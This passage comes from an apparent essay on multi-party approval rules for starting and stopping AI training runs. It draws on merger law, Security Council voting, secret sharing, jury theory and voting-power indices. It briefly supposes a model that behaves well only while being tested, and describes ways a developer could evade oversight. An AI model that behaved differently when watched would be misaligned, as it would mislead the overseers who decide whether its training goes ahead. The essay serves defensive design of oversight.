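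The default also determines which side has to act. If silence stops the run, D has to get the outsiders to reply. If silence allows it, R has to notice the application, read it and object in time, and D gains from anything that slows R down. D could apply just before a holiday, or file five applications at once. Stopping is therefore the safer default for actions that nobody can undo. Allowing seems reasonable for a small change to a model that D can withdraw the next day.

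Different parties can have different defaults. A rule might require D and R to approve and fewer than two auditors to object. R's silence then stops the run, but the auditors' silence does not, so overworked auditors can no longer delay it by failing to respond. If all three auditors are silent, D and R decide alone.

Counting objections would let training continue during the regulator's two-month closure, discussed earlier, and R would keep its veto while it was open. But during the closure D and the auditors it pays would decide alone, which the designer wanted to forbid. That may be tolerable if R closes unexpectedly for a day or two. It is much less tolerable if a budget dispute closes R, because D can see the dispute coming and time its application to match.

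#### Merger review

American merger law uses the second default. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they may complete the deal. If an agency makes a "second request" for information before the period ends, the wait normally ends 30 days after both companies comply.

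An agency that still objects has to persuade a court to stop the merger, so it is weaker than a veto holder. If the agency stays silent, the merger can go ahead.

The second request would be worth copying in a rule for AI. Asking a question takes far less work than preparing a reasoned objection, so a busy regulator can preserve its chance to object, and the developer cannot withhold information until the deadline passes. The rule would have to limit the questions, though, or R could block a run indefinitely without ever objecting to it.

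The agencies can also challenge a merger after the companies complete it, although breaking up a merged company is hard. Nobody can recall published model weights, so a waiting period suits a training run better than the publication of weights.

### Abstentions in the Security Council

According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a Security Council decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes from the fifteen members, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

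If every member has to vote yes or no, a minimal blocking coalition is still either any one permanent member or any seven elected members, because seven votes against leave at most eight in favour.

Read literally, the Charter's phrase about concurring votes would also make a permanent member's abstention a veto. In practice, the Security Council counts neither voluntary abstention nor absence as a veto, and an official United Nations review of its practice treats both as questions raised by this wording. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it. If that abstention were a veto, the Council could never make such a decision about a permanent member's own dispute.

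So a resolution passes if it has nine votes in favour and no permanent member votes against it. Blocking now takes two forms:

- **By objecting:** any permanent member can block alone.
- **By withholding support:** any seven members can block, because they leave only eight votes. It makes no difference whether they are permanent or elected.

An elected member's vote against a resolution has the same effect as an abstention. A permanent member can support a resolution, block it, or let it pass without endorsing it.

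Because a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution, many more groups of members can pass one. If every member has to vote yes or no, 848 groups can pass a resolution. If the other members abstain, any nine or more supporters are enough, which makes 9,949 groups. In December 1973 the Council adopted resolution 344 with ten votes in favour while France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States abstained. At least nine of the ten votes came from elected members, so the resolution did not need the support of any permanent member. Four permanent members rarely abstain together. Resolution 2504, passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour, was only the fourth adopted with four such abstentions, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*.

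A member that must object in order to veto cannot veto when it is absent. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the UN Security Council, so it could not veto the resolution that recommended military help for South Korea. A regulator with the same kind of veto could not use it while its offices were closed.

#### Voting games with abstention

Voting theorists model such rules as (3,2) simple games, in which each voter has three answers to choose from and the vote has two outcomes. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (2020) covers the general case of (j,k) games, with j levels of approval and k levels of outcome. A rule is monotone if a party never makes an action harder to authorise by moving from objecting to abstaining, or from abstaining to approving.

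A list of authorising coalitions cannot describe such a game, because two votes with the same supporters can have different results. Nine elected members can pass a resolution if the permanent members all abstain, but not if a permanent member votes against it.

A points system can still express the Security Council's rule. Each vote in favour adds one point, an abstention adds none, a permanent member's vote against subtracts six, and the quota is nine. A single veto then defeats even fourteen votes in favour, since 14 − 6 = 8. But *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) reports that theorists had proposed several definitions of a weighted (j,k) game without finding a fully satisfactory one.

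### A rule with three outcomes

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* describes a rule in which evaluators can approve, reject or abstain, and the vote itself can have three outcomes. The system works through them in this order:

1. It rejects the request if any veto holder rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a limit r.
2. Otherwise, it approves the request if the number of approvals reaches a quorum k.
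3. Otherwise, it escalates the request, for example to a human reviewer.

The prototype has seven evaluators in five classes: two that check policy, two that check which other systems depend on the target, one that assesses risk, one that simulates the change, and one that brings in a person. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes. If the change affects a protected resource, the dependency checkers and the person also hold vetoes. The paper gives no value for r, so the examples below assume it is 3.

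| Votes on a high-risk change to a protected resource | Approve | Reject | Abstain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, risk and simulation approve, the rest abstain | 4 | 0 | 3 | Approved |
| The same, but one dependency checker rejects | 4 | 1 | 2 | Rejected by veto |
| The same as the first row, but simulation abstains | 3 | 0 | 4 | Escalated |
| Policy and risk reject, the rest approve | 4 | 3 | 0 | Rejected by number |

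In the first row, the change goes ahead even though all three veto holders abstained, as can happen in the Security Council. In the last row, the change meets the quorum of four approvals, but the rejections take priority because the system checks them first.

The missing value of r matters. With seven evaluators, a quorum of four and r set at 4, a vote without abstentions is decisive unless the four approvals come from only two classes. If r is 3, three rejections can defeat four approvals. If r is 5, a vote of three in favour and four against goes to escalation. This deliberately leaves a gap like the one that separate permitted and blocking lists can leave by accident.

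The paper tests this rule only in part. Its 10,000 simulated requests included 2,400 unsafe ones, none of which the system approved. Of these, 350 should have been vetoed and 200 involved malformed output from an evaluator. The paper reports that the system "rejected or escalated" all 550 but does not give separate counts, and a system that escalated every request would have scored just as well. None of the five kinds of unsafe request involved an evaluator that failed to reply. The results are therefore evidence that a veto or a malformed vote cannot be counted as an approval, but they do not show whether the system chooses correctly between rejection and escalation or handles silence well.

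An action stays blocked while the request for it is under escalation, but whoever receives the request may also fail to answer. A rule for training runs could send undecided cases from the auditors to a panel and then to a minister, but it would still need a default outcome in case the minister does nothing.

### Secret sharing with a veto

In an ordinary secret-sharing scheme, a party can refuse only by withholding its share, which has no effect if the others have enough shares without it. In his 1989 conference paper *How to Say "No"*, Albrecht Beutelspacher used projective geometry to construct threshold schemes in which a large enough minority can prevent everyone else from reconstructing the secret. Other cryptographers later added the same feature to Shamir's scheme using tools from error-correcting codes.

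A deliberately false share resembles a garbled symbol in a transmission, and an error-correcting decoder can repair a few of them. In Shamir's scheme with threshold k, a standard decoder that receives m shares, e of them false, is guaranteed to recover the secret only if m is at least k + 2e. With seven shares and a threshold of three, it can correct two false shares but may fail with three.

A false share can act as a veto only if it enters the calculation. In this example, any three honest shareholders could meet without the objectors and reconstruct the secret. A cryptographic veto therefore depends on a device that collects every party's answer and that the approvers cannot bypass.

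Such a device also has to confirm that no objection is on its way. If it waits only until a deadline, D could start its run by cutting the connection to an auditor that was about to object. If the rule counted approvals instead, cutting the connection would leave D one approval short.

### Starting a run and stopping it

Suppose D's run takes twelve weeks, and in the fifth week R learns something that would have made it refuse. If R's approval covered the whole run, R can no longer block it by withholding approval. The rules then need to name coalitions that can authorise a halt, such as the holders of the halting key described earlier. Otherwise, only D can stop the run.

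If the approval expires every two weeks, R can end the run in the sixth week by declining to renew, so it does not need a separate power to stop. Any two auditors, or any other coalition that could have blocked the start, can do the same. They do not have to object, because the run now ends if they stay silent, whereas under a single approval it would continue. OpenAI's automatic pause similarly stops the work when nobody acknowledges an alert.

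Requiring regular renewal risks stopping a harmless run because somebody was late. A twelve-week run with fortnightly renewal needs five renewals after the start. If a harmless run has a 98 per cent chance of getting each one, independently of the others, it has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching the end without interruption. Weekly renewal requires eleven renewals, which lowers that chance to about 80 per cent but halves the longest time a run can continue after the parties have lost confidence in it.

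Frequent renewal may also become a formality. An auditor that has approved ten requests without incident is likely to read the eleventh less carefully. Fewer renewals, each due when D has new test results, would probably get more attention than weekly ones.

When approval for a training run expires, D's computers usually sit idle for a time, but D can save its progress and resume later. If hospitals or other customers depend on a deployed model, it would be more sensible for an expired approval to block new customers and new uses first, and to end the existing service only after a notice period.

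#### Approvals that expire by themselves

An expiry date is useful only if the system rejects expired approvals. The prototype in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* turns each approval into a temporary credential, with a median lifetime of five minutes for destructive actions. In 300 tests, the system refused every attempt to reuse a credential after it had expired or for a different action or resource.

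*Timed Secret Sharing*, by Kavousi, Abadi and Jovanovic, uses short-lived proofs, which stop being convincing after a set time. Such a proof shows that either the claim is true or somebody has completed a long calculation that extra computers cannot speed up. The calculation starts from a random number that nobody could have known in advance. If the proof arrives before anyone could have finished the calculation, the claim must be true, but anyone could have forged a proof that arrives later.

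The same paper describes how to enforce a waiting period. The person who divides the secret puts each share inside a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of sequential computation to open. Even if everyone holding a share colludes, they cannot reconstruct the secret early. For a training run, this would give objectors a period that no coalition could waive, but it would delay an urgent and harmless run just as much.

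#### Emergency stops

Renewal is too slow if a model starts attacking other computers during an approval period, so the designer may let any one outsider halt the run at once. This protects against a danger only A3 has noticed, but it also gives A3 a veto.

A time limit can reduce this risk. Suppose R or any auditor can halt the run for 72 hours, after which it resumes unless R or two auditors have objected. A3 can then stop the run long enough to present its evidence, but needs R or another auditor to keep the run stopped. The rule should prevent A3 from halting the run again on the same evidence, or repeated pauses would amount to a permanent veto.

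If R or two auditors object, D needs a way to restart the run later. Requiring the original approval again, from D, R and two auditors, seems right after a real danger, but after a false alarm it might give an opponent of the run a second chance to block it. The people who authorise an emergency stop should therefore have to state what D must do to end the stop.

Emergencies can also be a reason to *start* something quickly. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* allows "break-glass" approval in an emergency. The usual voting requirements may change, but the system still limits the action, keeps a record and requires a review afterwards. The credentials last a median of two minutes. In the test, the system processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but the paper does not report how often it accepted a false claim of emergency. False claims are the main danger of such an exception, because D has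 a reason to call every run urgent if doing so reduces the approvals it needs.

#### Thresholds that fall with time

Some Bitcoin wallets require fewer signatures the longer the money stays where it is. *Decaying Multisig*, the documentation for one such wallet, Smart Vaults, describes an account that could need all three keys at first, two after a year, and one after five years. An owner who loses a key can then regain access by waiting. It also suggests that a company board could lower its threshold from 67 to 51 per cent over time, so that a minority could not block the funds forever.

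The board's threshold never falls below a majority, so opposing groups still cannot both authorise payments, whereas in the three-key example any holder can act alone once one key is enough.

Kavousi and colleagues give another reason for a falling threshold. When only some of the people who hold shares of a secret have to act, each may wait for the others. Auditors could do the same, since testing a model is expensive and only two of the three have to approve it. In the paper's scheme, shareholders gradually receive extra shares, so fewer of them are needed to reconstruct the secret. This helps if some drop out, but it also means that a group of corrupt shareholders will eventually be able to reconstruct the secret alone, so the honest ones have to act before then.

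That pressure works badly for approvals. Suppose D and R need approval from two auditors for the first 30 days, from one for the next 30, and from none after that. If D has captured R, D can wait 60 days and start the run without any auditor's approval. Colluders can always wait, so a designer has to check the list of forbidden coalitions against the lowest threshold the rule ever reaches.

A safer version lowers the threshold only when the remaining auditors are silent. D, R and any two of the three auditors can always authorise the action. After 30 days, D, R and one auditor can authorise it if neither of the other two auditors has objected. An auditor that never replies then loses its influence, but one that has found a danger can keep the two-auditor threshold in force by objecting.

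## Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and the power of each party

Parties that answer on time can still misjudge a run. A *wrong approval* authorises an action that should have been stopped, and a *wrong refusal* stops one that should have gone ahead. With the same parties, a stricter rule produces fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. The size of both changes depends on how often the parties err and, above all, on whether they err on the same runs.

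### Independent errors

Suppose that each of the five parties misjudges 10 per cent of safe runs and 10 per cent of dangerous runs, and that one party's error doesn't make another's more likely.

In the running example, a dangerous run goes ahead only if D, R and at least two auditors misjudge it. Exactly two of the three auditors do so with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance of a wrong approval is therefore:

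0.1 × 0.1 × (0.027 + 0.001) = 0.00028, or 0.028 per cent

A safe run goes ahead if D, R and at least two auditors judge it correctly. Exactly two auditors do so with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The chance of a wrong refusal is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.243 + 0.729) = 0.213, or 21.3 per cent

Under the 3-of-5 rule, a wrong approval needs three, four or five errors, so its probability is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856. The same calculation works for the other thresholds.

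| Rule | Wrong approvals (% of dangerous runs) | Wrong refusals (% of safe runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41.0 | 0.001 |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1 | 0.046 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046 | 8.1 |
| Running example | 0.028 | 21.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 | 41.0 |

The columns mirror each other because of duality. A dangerous run goes ahead when the parties in error form an authorising coalition, and a safe run stops when they form a blocking coalition. Replacing a rule with its dual therefore swaps the two error rates. The 3-of-5 rule is its own dual, so its two error rates are equal.

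The running example differs from the 4-of-5 rule only in refusing two coalitions: everyone except D and everyone except R. Refusing them prevents 18 wrong approvals per 100,000 dangerous runs but causes about 13,000 wrong refusals per 100,000 safe ones. If all the parties are equally accurate, the vetoes of D and R are hard to justify as protection against error. D's veto has a different purpose, since nobody else should be able to start D's run. R's veto needs another justification, such as better information or public accountability.

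D's own approval may also filter out very little, because a developer that applies for a run usually wants it. If D approves everything it proposes, the other parties let through 0.28 per cent of the dangerous runs, ten times the figure above, and stop 12.5 per cent of the safe ones.

### How strict the rule should be

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied organisations whose members share a goal but misjudge projects. In their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the best number of approvals depends on the size of the committee, the accuracy of its members, and the ratio of the total harm from bad projects to the total benefit from good ones if the committee accepted every project.

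Suppose there is one dangerous run for every 100 safe ones, and a dangerous run does 1,000 times as much harm as a safe run does good. The ratio is then 1,000 / 100 = 10. Each approval from a party that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that a run is safe by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. The run is worth authorising if the combined factor exceeds the ratio:

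- Three approvals and two refusals give a factor of 9, which is too low.
- Four approvals and one refusal give 9³ = 729, which is ample.

So the best threshold is four of five. If a dangerous run did 100,000 times as much harm as a safe run does good, the ratio would be 1,000 and all five would have to approve. If the ratio were above 9⁵ = 59,049, even five approvals would not justify a run, and the developer would need better evidence or more reviewers.

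The same arithmetic can justify a veto. Suppose R is right 99 per cent of the time and the others 90 per cent. If only R refuses, the factor is 9⁴ / 99, or about 66. If only one auditor refuses, it is 9² × 99, or about 8,000. At a ratio of 1,000, R's refusal should stop the run, but a single auditor's should not. Seniority is not enough to justify a regulator's veto under this arithmetic, because the regulator must be much more accurate than the auditors.

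#### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared two ways of arranging reviewers. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level. In a *polyarchy*, any one reviewer can accept a project, and a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another. With two reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the hierarchy accepts 81 per cent of good projects and 1 per cent of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 99 per cent of good projects and 19 per cent of bad ones.

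The two arrangements lead to different decisions only when one reviewer approves a project and the other refuses it. If such projects are worth having on average, the polyarchy is better because it accepts them. Otherwise, the hierarchy is better.

Combining hierarchies and polyarchies can reduce both kinds of error. Take the two countries from earlier, each with a regulator and an auditor, where the pair from either country can license a chip. Each pair is a small hierarchy, and the two pairs together form a polyarchy. A safe application is approved with probability 1 − (1 − 0.9²)² = 96.4 per cent, and a dangerous one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1²)² = 2.0 per cent. A single reviewer would approve 90 per cent of safe applications and 10 per cent of dangerous ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that repeating the construction with enough layers brings both error rates as close to zero as desired,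 so only the cost of reviewing prevents perfect decisions.

The number of reviews depends on whether members review simultaneously or in turn. A committee of five always does five reviews. A hierarchy of five also needs every member's approval, but it stops at the first refusal, so it averages about 4.1 reviews for a safe run and 1.1 for a dangerous one. Reviewing in turn takes longer, though, and Sah and Stiglitz note that the delay can cancel the saving. If most proposed runs are safe, a developer would probably prefer five simultaneous reviews to five in a row.

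### When one approval is enough

Under a 1-of-5 rule, 41 per cent of dangerous runs go ahead even though each party is right 90 per cent of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse, which the first section mentioned as an argument for shared control. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that it can arise without selfishness or bias. Each agent in their model wants to act only if the action benefits everyone, but estimates the benefit with random error. The action happens if the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high.

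Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly rises to almost 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. The same problem arises when any one of several governments can grant the chip licence, or when each developer decides alone.

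Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one agent can *spoil* an action that needs everyone. Their example is the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, which is why unanimity stops 41 per cent of safe runs in the table. A designer who gives everyone a veto to avoid the unilateralist's curse therefore trades wrong approvals for wrong refusals.

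The paper suggests several remedies. The agents can pool what they know, hold a majority vote, or each demand stronger evidence before acting alone. If the action's value and the agents' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average action is worth nothing, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when two agents can act, and above 1 when four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, argues that people are wrong to think the curse afflicts all agents however they reason. Agents who allow for the curse can avoid much of the harm, but they have to know roughly how many others could act, and competing laboratories may not know this.

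A harder objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear that their principle would have done good on balance if everyone had always followed it, but they answer that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to defend acting alone. For approvals, a better answer is that a joint rule does not have to silence anybody. It stops D from training alone, but an auditor who disagrees with the result can still publish its reasons.

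### Errors with a shared cause

The figures so far depend heavily on independence. Suppose that in 2 per cent of dangerous cases, misleading evidence deceives all five parties at once. D's test results might contain a fault that nobody else can see, or the model might behave well only while it is being tested. In the other 98 per cent of cases, the parties err independently as before. The running example's chance of a wrong approval becomes:

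0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00028 = 0.0203, or 2.03 per cent

| Rule | Wrong approvals, independent errors (%) | Wrong approvals with a shared cause (%) | Wrong refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.856 | 2.84 | 0.856 |
| Running example | 0.028 | 2.03 | 21.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 41.0 |

Moving from the running example to unanimity removes 96 per cent of the wrong approvals if errors are independent. With the shared cause, it removes about 1 per cent and still nearly doubles the wrong refusals. Adding a thousand approvers who read the same evidence would leave the rate of wrong approvals at 2 per cent. Extra approvers protect against errors that each makes separately, such as overlooking a result or reading carelessly, but not against a false report that convinces them all, as a false display convinced the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

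Separate evidence helps only if the parties who are not deceived can block the run together. If only A3 runs its own tests and everyone else relies on D's report, A3 may discover the danger but be unable to stop the run, because D, R, A1 and A2 can authorise it without A3. The money would be better spent on independent tests for R or for two of the auditors.

A shared cause of error can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety than four approvals and one refusal. In the example, all five parties approve 59 per cent of safe runs and 2 per cent of dangerous ones, so five approvals multiply the odds of safety by about 30. Exactly four parties approve 33 per cent of safe runs but only 0.044 per cent of dangerous ones, because the shared deception would have deceived the fifth party too. Four approvals and one refusal therefore multiply the odds by about 740.

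*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges somebody may have captured. An honest court and a captured one look most alike when the judges are unanimous, and the paper interprets the rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that a unanimous vote to convict leads to acquittal as a response to this problem. Copying that rule for AI would be a mistake, because an approval rule that rejected unanimous approvals would not be monotone, and D could satisfy it by asking a friendly auditor to object. It seems wiser to treat quick and complete agreement as a reason to check where the evidence came from.

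### A limit on correlation

A designer can try to choose approvers who are unlikely to fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to panels of AI models that check changes to cloud systems, building on the design in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. An AI agent proposes a change, such as deleting old backups, and validators with different roles and from different model families vote on it.

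The system uses earlier cases to estimate how strongly the errors of each pair of validators are correlated. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. No pair on a panel may exceed a correlation limit, which is lower for changes that could do more damage. The paper gives no number for this limit. Without good evidence to the contrary, the system treats two validators from the same model family as highly correlated, up to 1. A riskier change also needs a higher level of weighted approval, and some validators can veto it if they are confident enough.

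He and Yu tested the system on scenarios they generated from templates. The main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved (%) | Safe changes rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7 | 2.1 |
| The proposing agent checks itself | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Panel from one model family | 21.0 | 6.8 |
| Full system | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Full system without the diversity requirement | 6.9 | 4.0 |
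| Full system without vetoes | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The panel from one model family had up to seven members but did no better at stopping unsafe changes than a single agent checking its own work. This fits the calculation above, but comparing the panel with the full system exaggerates the effect of diversity. The panel used only compact, fast models, whereas the full system could also use two leading ones, so some of the improvement may come from better validators. The row without the diversity requirement is a fairer comparison and still shows a large effect. The 0.3 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents only about two wrong approvals in 600 trials on unsafe changes.

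The paper also simulated increasing correlation between the validators' errors. Unsafe approvals by the full system rose from 0.1 per cent at a correlation of 0 to 0.8 per cent at 0.5, 2.6 per cent at 0.75 and 8.4 per cent at 1.

These figures may understate the risk at moderate correlations, because pairwise correlation does not determine how often all parties fail together. The simulation linked the parties' errors with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that makes complete joint failure much rarer than a common cause does at the same pairwise correlation. In the five-party example with a shared cause, the correlation between any two parties' errors on dangerous runs is only about 0.15, yet the shared cause produces nearly all the wrong approvals. He and Yu describe a more cautious calculation that would assume the worst joint pattern consistent with the pairwise estimates, but they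 leave it for later work.

Rare shared failures are also hard to find in advance. If a shared deception affects 2 per cent of dangerous cases, there is about a 55 per cent chance that none of the 30 unsafe scenarios in the calibration set would include it. A regulator would have far fewer than 30 dangerous training runs to learn from, so it would have to judge the auditors' independence mainly from their methods, funding and sources of evidence.

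### Signing against one's own evidence

The calculations also assume that each party votes as its evidence suggests. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that sensible jurors may not vote this way, and that a jury that must be unanimous to convict can therefore convict *more* innocent people than one that decides by majority.

Their argument starts from the fact that a juror's vote matters only if it changes the verdict. When conviction needs unanimity, that happens only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence should therefore assume that they have. If the others voted honestly, all of them saw signs of guilt, and the juror is probably the one who is mistaken, so the juror votes to convict. But the others can reason in the same way, which makes their votes less informative about the evidence. In equilibrium, jurors who lean towards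 innocence sometimes vote to convict.

Under a unanimous approval rule, everyone must agree before a run goes ahead, just as every juror must agree to convict. Convicting an innocent person therefore corresponds to authorising a dangerous run, and a juror who leans towards innocence corresponds to an auditor who has found a warning sign. The model fits approvals quite well, because a run with too few approvals is refused, whereas a divided jury may lead to a new trial.

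Suppose the five parties with independent 10 per cent errors all accept the earlier ratio of 10 between the harm from dangerous runs and the benefit of safe ones. All five must approve, and A3 finds a warning sign. A3's signature matters only if the other four sign. If they are honest, their four approvals and A3's warning together multiply the odds of safety by 729, which is far above 10, so A3 should sign.

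If every party reasons like this, they settle where a party with a warning is indifferent between signing and refusing. Here, a party with a warning signs about 22 per cent of the time. Each party then approves a dangerous run with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.30, and a safe one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.22, or about 0.92.

| Rule and behaviour | Wrong approvals (%) | Wrong refusals (%) |
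|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5, honest votes | 0.001 | 41.0 |
| 5 of 5, strategic votes | 0.24 | 33.3 |
| 4 of 5, honest votes | 0.046 | 8.1 |

Under the 4-of-5 rule, nobody has a reason to vote dishonestly. A3's vote matters only if three of the others approve and one refuses. Adding A3's own warning leaves three signals that the run is safe against two that it is dangerous. This favours safety by a factor of 9, and A3 should still refuse. So with strategic voters, unanimity authorises about five times as many dangerous runs as the 4-of-5 rule and stops about four times as many safe ones.

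The effect disappears if the stakes are high enough. At a ratio of 1,000, the factor of 729 is too small to justify signing, so A3 should refuse. Unanimity backfires in this example only because it is stricter than the voters think the danger warrants. This is somewhat reassuring for runs that could end in catastrophe, provided the parties agree on how bad the catastrophe would be.

In the running example, a veto holder has more reason than an auditor to ignore its own warning. R's vote matters if D and at least two auditors approve. Their approvals multiply the odds of safety by about 312, or 35 after counting R's warning, so R should approve at a ratio of 10. An auditor's vote matters only if D, R and exactly one other auditor approve. If the auditor has a warning of its own, there are again three in favour and two against, so it should refuse.

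Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, extend the argument to evidence of varying strength, where each juror votes to convict if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. As the jury grows, the chance of a wrong verdict falls towards zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity, where it stays above a positive minimum. This is a further reason not to expect safety from adding signatories to a unanimous rule, although approval panels are too small for the limit to matter much.

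#### What happens when the parties talk

Jurors discuss a case before they vote, and auditors can exchange reports. According to Duggan and Martinelli, Coughlan found in 1997 that a single non-binding straw vote can remove the problem if the jurors want the same thing and each juror's evidence simply points one way or the other. In the five-party example, after a straw vote of four to one, everyone would know that the factor is 729, and all five would sign. After a straw vote of three to two, they would refuse. Unanimity with discussion would therefore have the same error rates as the 4-of-5 rule, 0.046 per cent for wrong approvals and 8.1 per cent for wrong refusals.

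Duggan and Martinelli add that a few straw votes may not convey everything if the evidence varies by degree. An auditor's finding usually does, so a written report would work better than a show of hands. The assumption of a shared goal is a bigger weakness. If D cares less about accidents than R does, D has a reason to hide its doubts in the straw vote. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

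#### Laboratory juries

Experiments support Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument about individual votes better than their prediction about verdicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three or six people that needed either a majority or unanimity to convict, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict although their own information pointed to innocence. Yet the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

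McKelvey and Palfrey could account for both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better vote but sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes matter more under unanimity because a single vote to acquit prevents conviction. If each of six people who meant to convict had a 10 per cent chance of voting the other way, 47 per cent of the convictions would fail. Such mistakes would also protect against wrong approvals, but they would stop safe runs just as readily.

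Theory predicts the same perverse result whether jurors vote simultaneously or in turn, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved significantly differently in the two cases. Letting the auditors see who has already signed could therefore change their decisions.

Unlike experimental subjects, professional auditors have to defend their signatures later. An auditor that signed despite a warning in its own files would struggle to explain that after an accident, which makes strategic signing less likely. The designer can strengthen this effect by requiring every auditor to submit its findings before anyone votes. R and the other auditors then see the warning itself instead of guessing at it from a vote.

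### Measuring each party's power

Both the strategic argument and the usual measures of voting power depend on cases when one party's vote decides the outcome. A party has a *swing* in an authorising coalition if the coalition could no longer authorise the action without it. The Banzhaf index counts these swings.

D and R each have a swing in all four of the running example's authorising coalitions. An auditor has a swing only in coalitions with exactly two auditors, and each auditor belongs to two of these. D and R therefore each have 29 per cent of the 14 swings, and each auditor has 14 per cent.

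The sociologist James Coleman defined three measures from the same information. The *power of a body to act* is the share of all coalitions that can authorise, here 4 / 32 = 12.5 per cent. A party's *power to prevent action* is its swings divided by the number of coalitions that can authorise. Its *power to initiate action* is its swings divided by the number of coalitions that cannot, which gives the share of those coalitions that could authorise if the party joined.

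| Party | Swings | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/28 = 0.14 |
| R | 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/28 = 0.14 |
| Each auditor | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/28 = 0.07 |

Coleman's distinction is more useful for approval rules than a single score. Under unanimity, each party has only one swing, but its power to prevent is 1 and its power to initiate is 1/31. Under the 3-of-5 rule, each party has six swings, and both powers are 6/16, or 0.375. An auditor in the running example can therefore prevent more than it could under a simple majority, but can initiate much less.

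A power to prevent of 0.5 means that in half of the authorising coalitions, A1's departure would leave too few members to authorise a run. It does not mean that A1 can block half of all runs, because A1 cannot block a run that everyone else approves.

These numbers treat every coalition as equally likely, as if each party decided by tossing a coin. That is reasonable for comparing draft rules before anyone knows how the parties will behave, but it describes real reviewers poorly. Suppose a run is safe and each party approves it with probability 0.9. R's vote is then decisive whenever D and at least two auditors approve, which happens 87 per cent of the time. A1's vote is decisive only if D, R and exactly one other auditor approve, which happens 15 per cent of the time. R is therefore six times as likely as A1 to decide the outcome, although it has only twice as many swings. For a dangerous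 run, which each party approves with probability 0.1, the chances are 0.28 per cent for R and 0.18 per cent for A1, so R is only about 1.6 times as likely to be decisive.

The indices also don't account for how strongly each party cares about the decision, what it knows and whom it is connected to. If one company owns A1 and A2 and they always vote alike, the written rule stays the same and the table still shows equal power for all three auditors. In practice the company has a veto and A3 has no power, because the company's two votes are enough without A3's, and A3's vote alone is not enough.

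## Enforcing the rule with keys and hardware

Measures of voting power assume that the vote determines whether the run starts. But D owns the computers, so it can start the run even if it loses the vote, unless the computers themselves check for approval.

Digital signatures make such a check possible. Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. R can use its private key to calculate a signature for a particular document. Anyone with R's public key can confirm that the signature fits the document, but cannot produce R's signature for a different one. Changing a single character of the document makes the signature invalid.

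An engineer enforces the approval rule on D's computers by storing the rule and the parties' public keys in a component that D cannot alter. D submits an exact description of the run, and the component lets the run start only if an authorising coalition has signed that description. The description must specify the machines, the maximum amount of computing and an expiry date. Otherwise D could use one approval for a second run or a larger one.

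### Split keys, separate signatures and threshold signatures

The parties can *split a secret key* that authorises the run, with each party holding a share. An authorising coalition combines its shares to rebuild the key and signs with it. However, whoever rebuilds the key then has all of it and can sign the next run alone. Splitting therefore suits a backup that people rarely open. For a series of training runs, the parties would need a new key each time.

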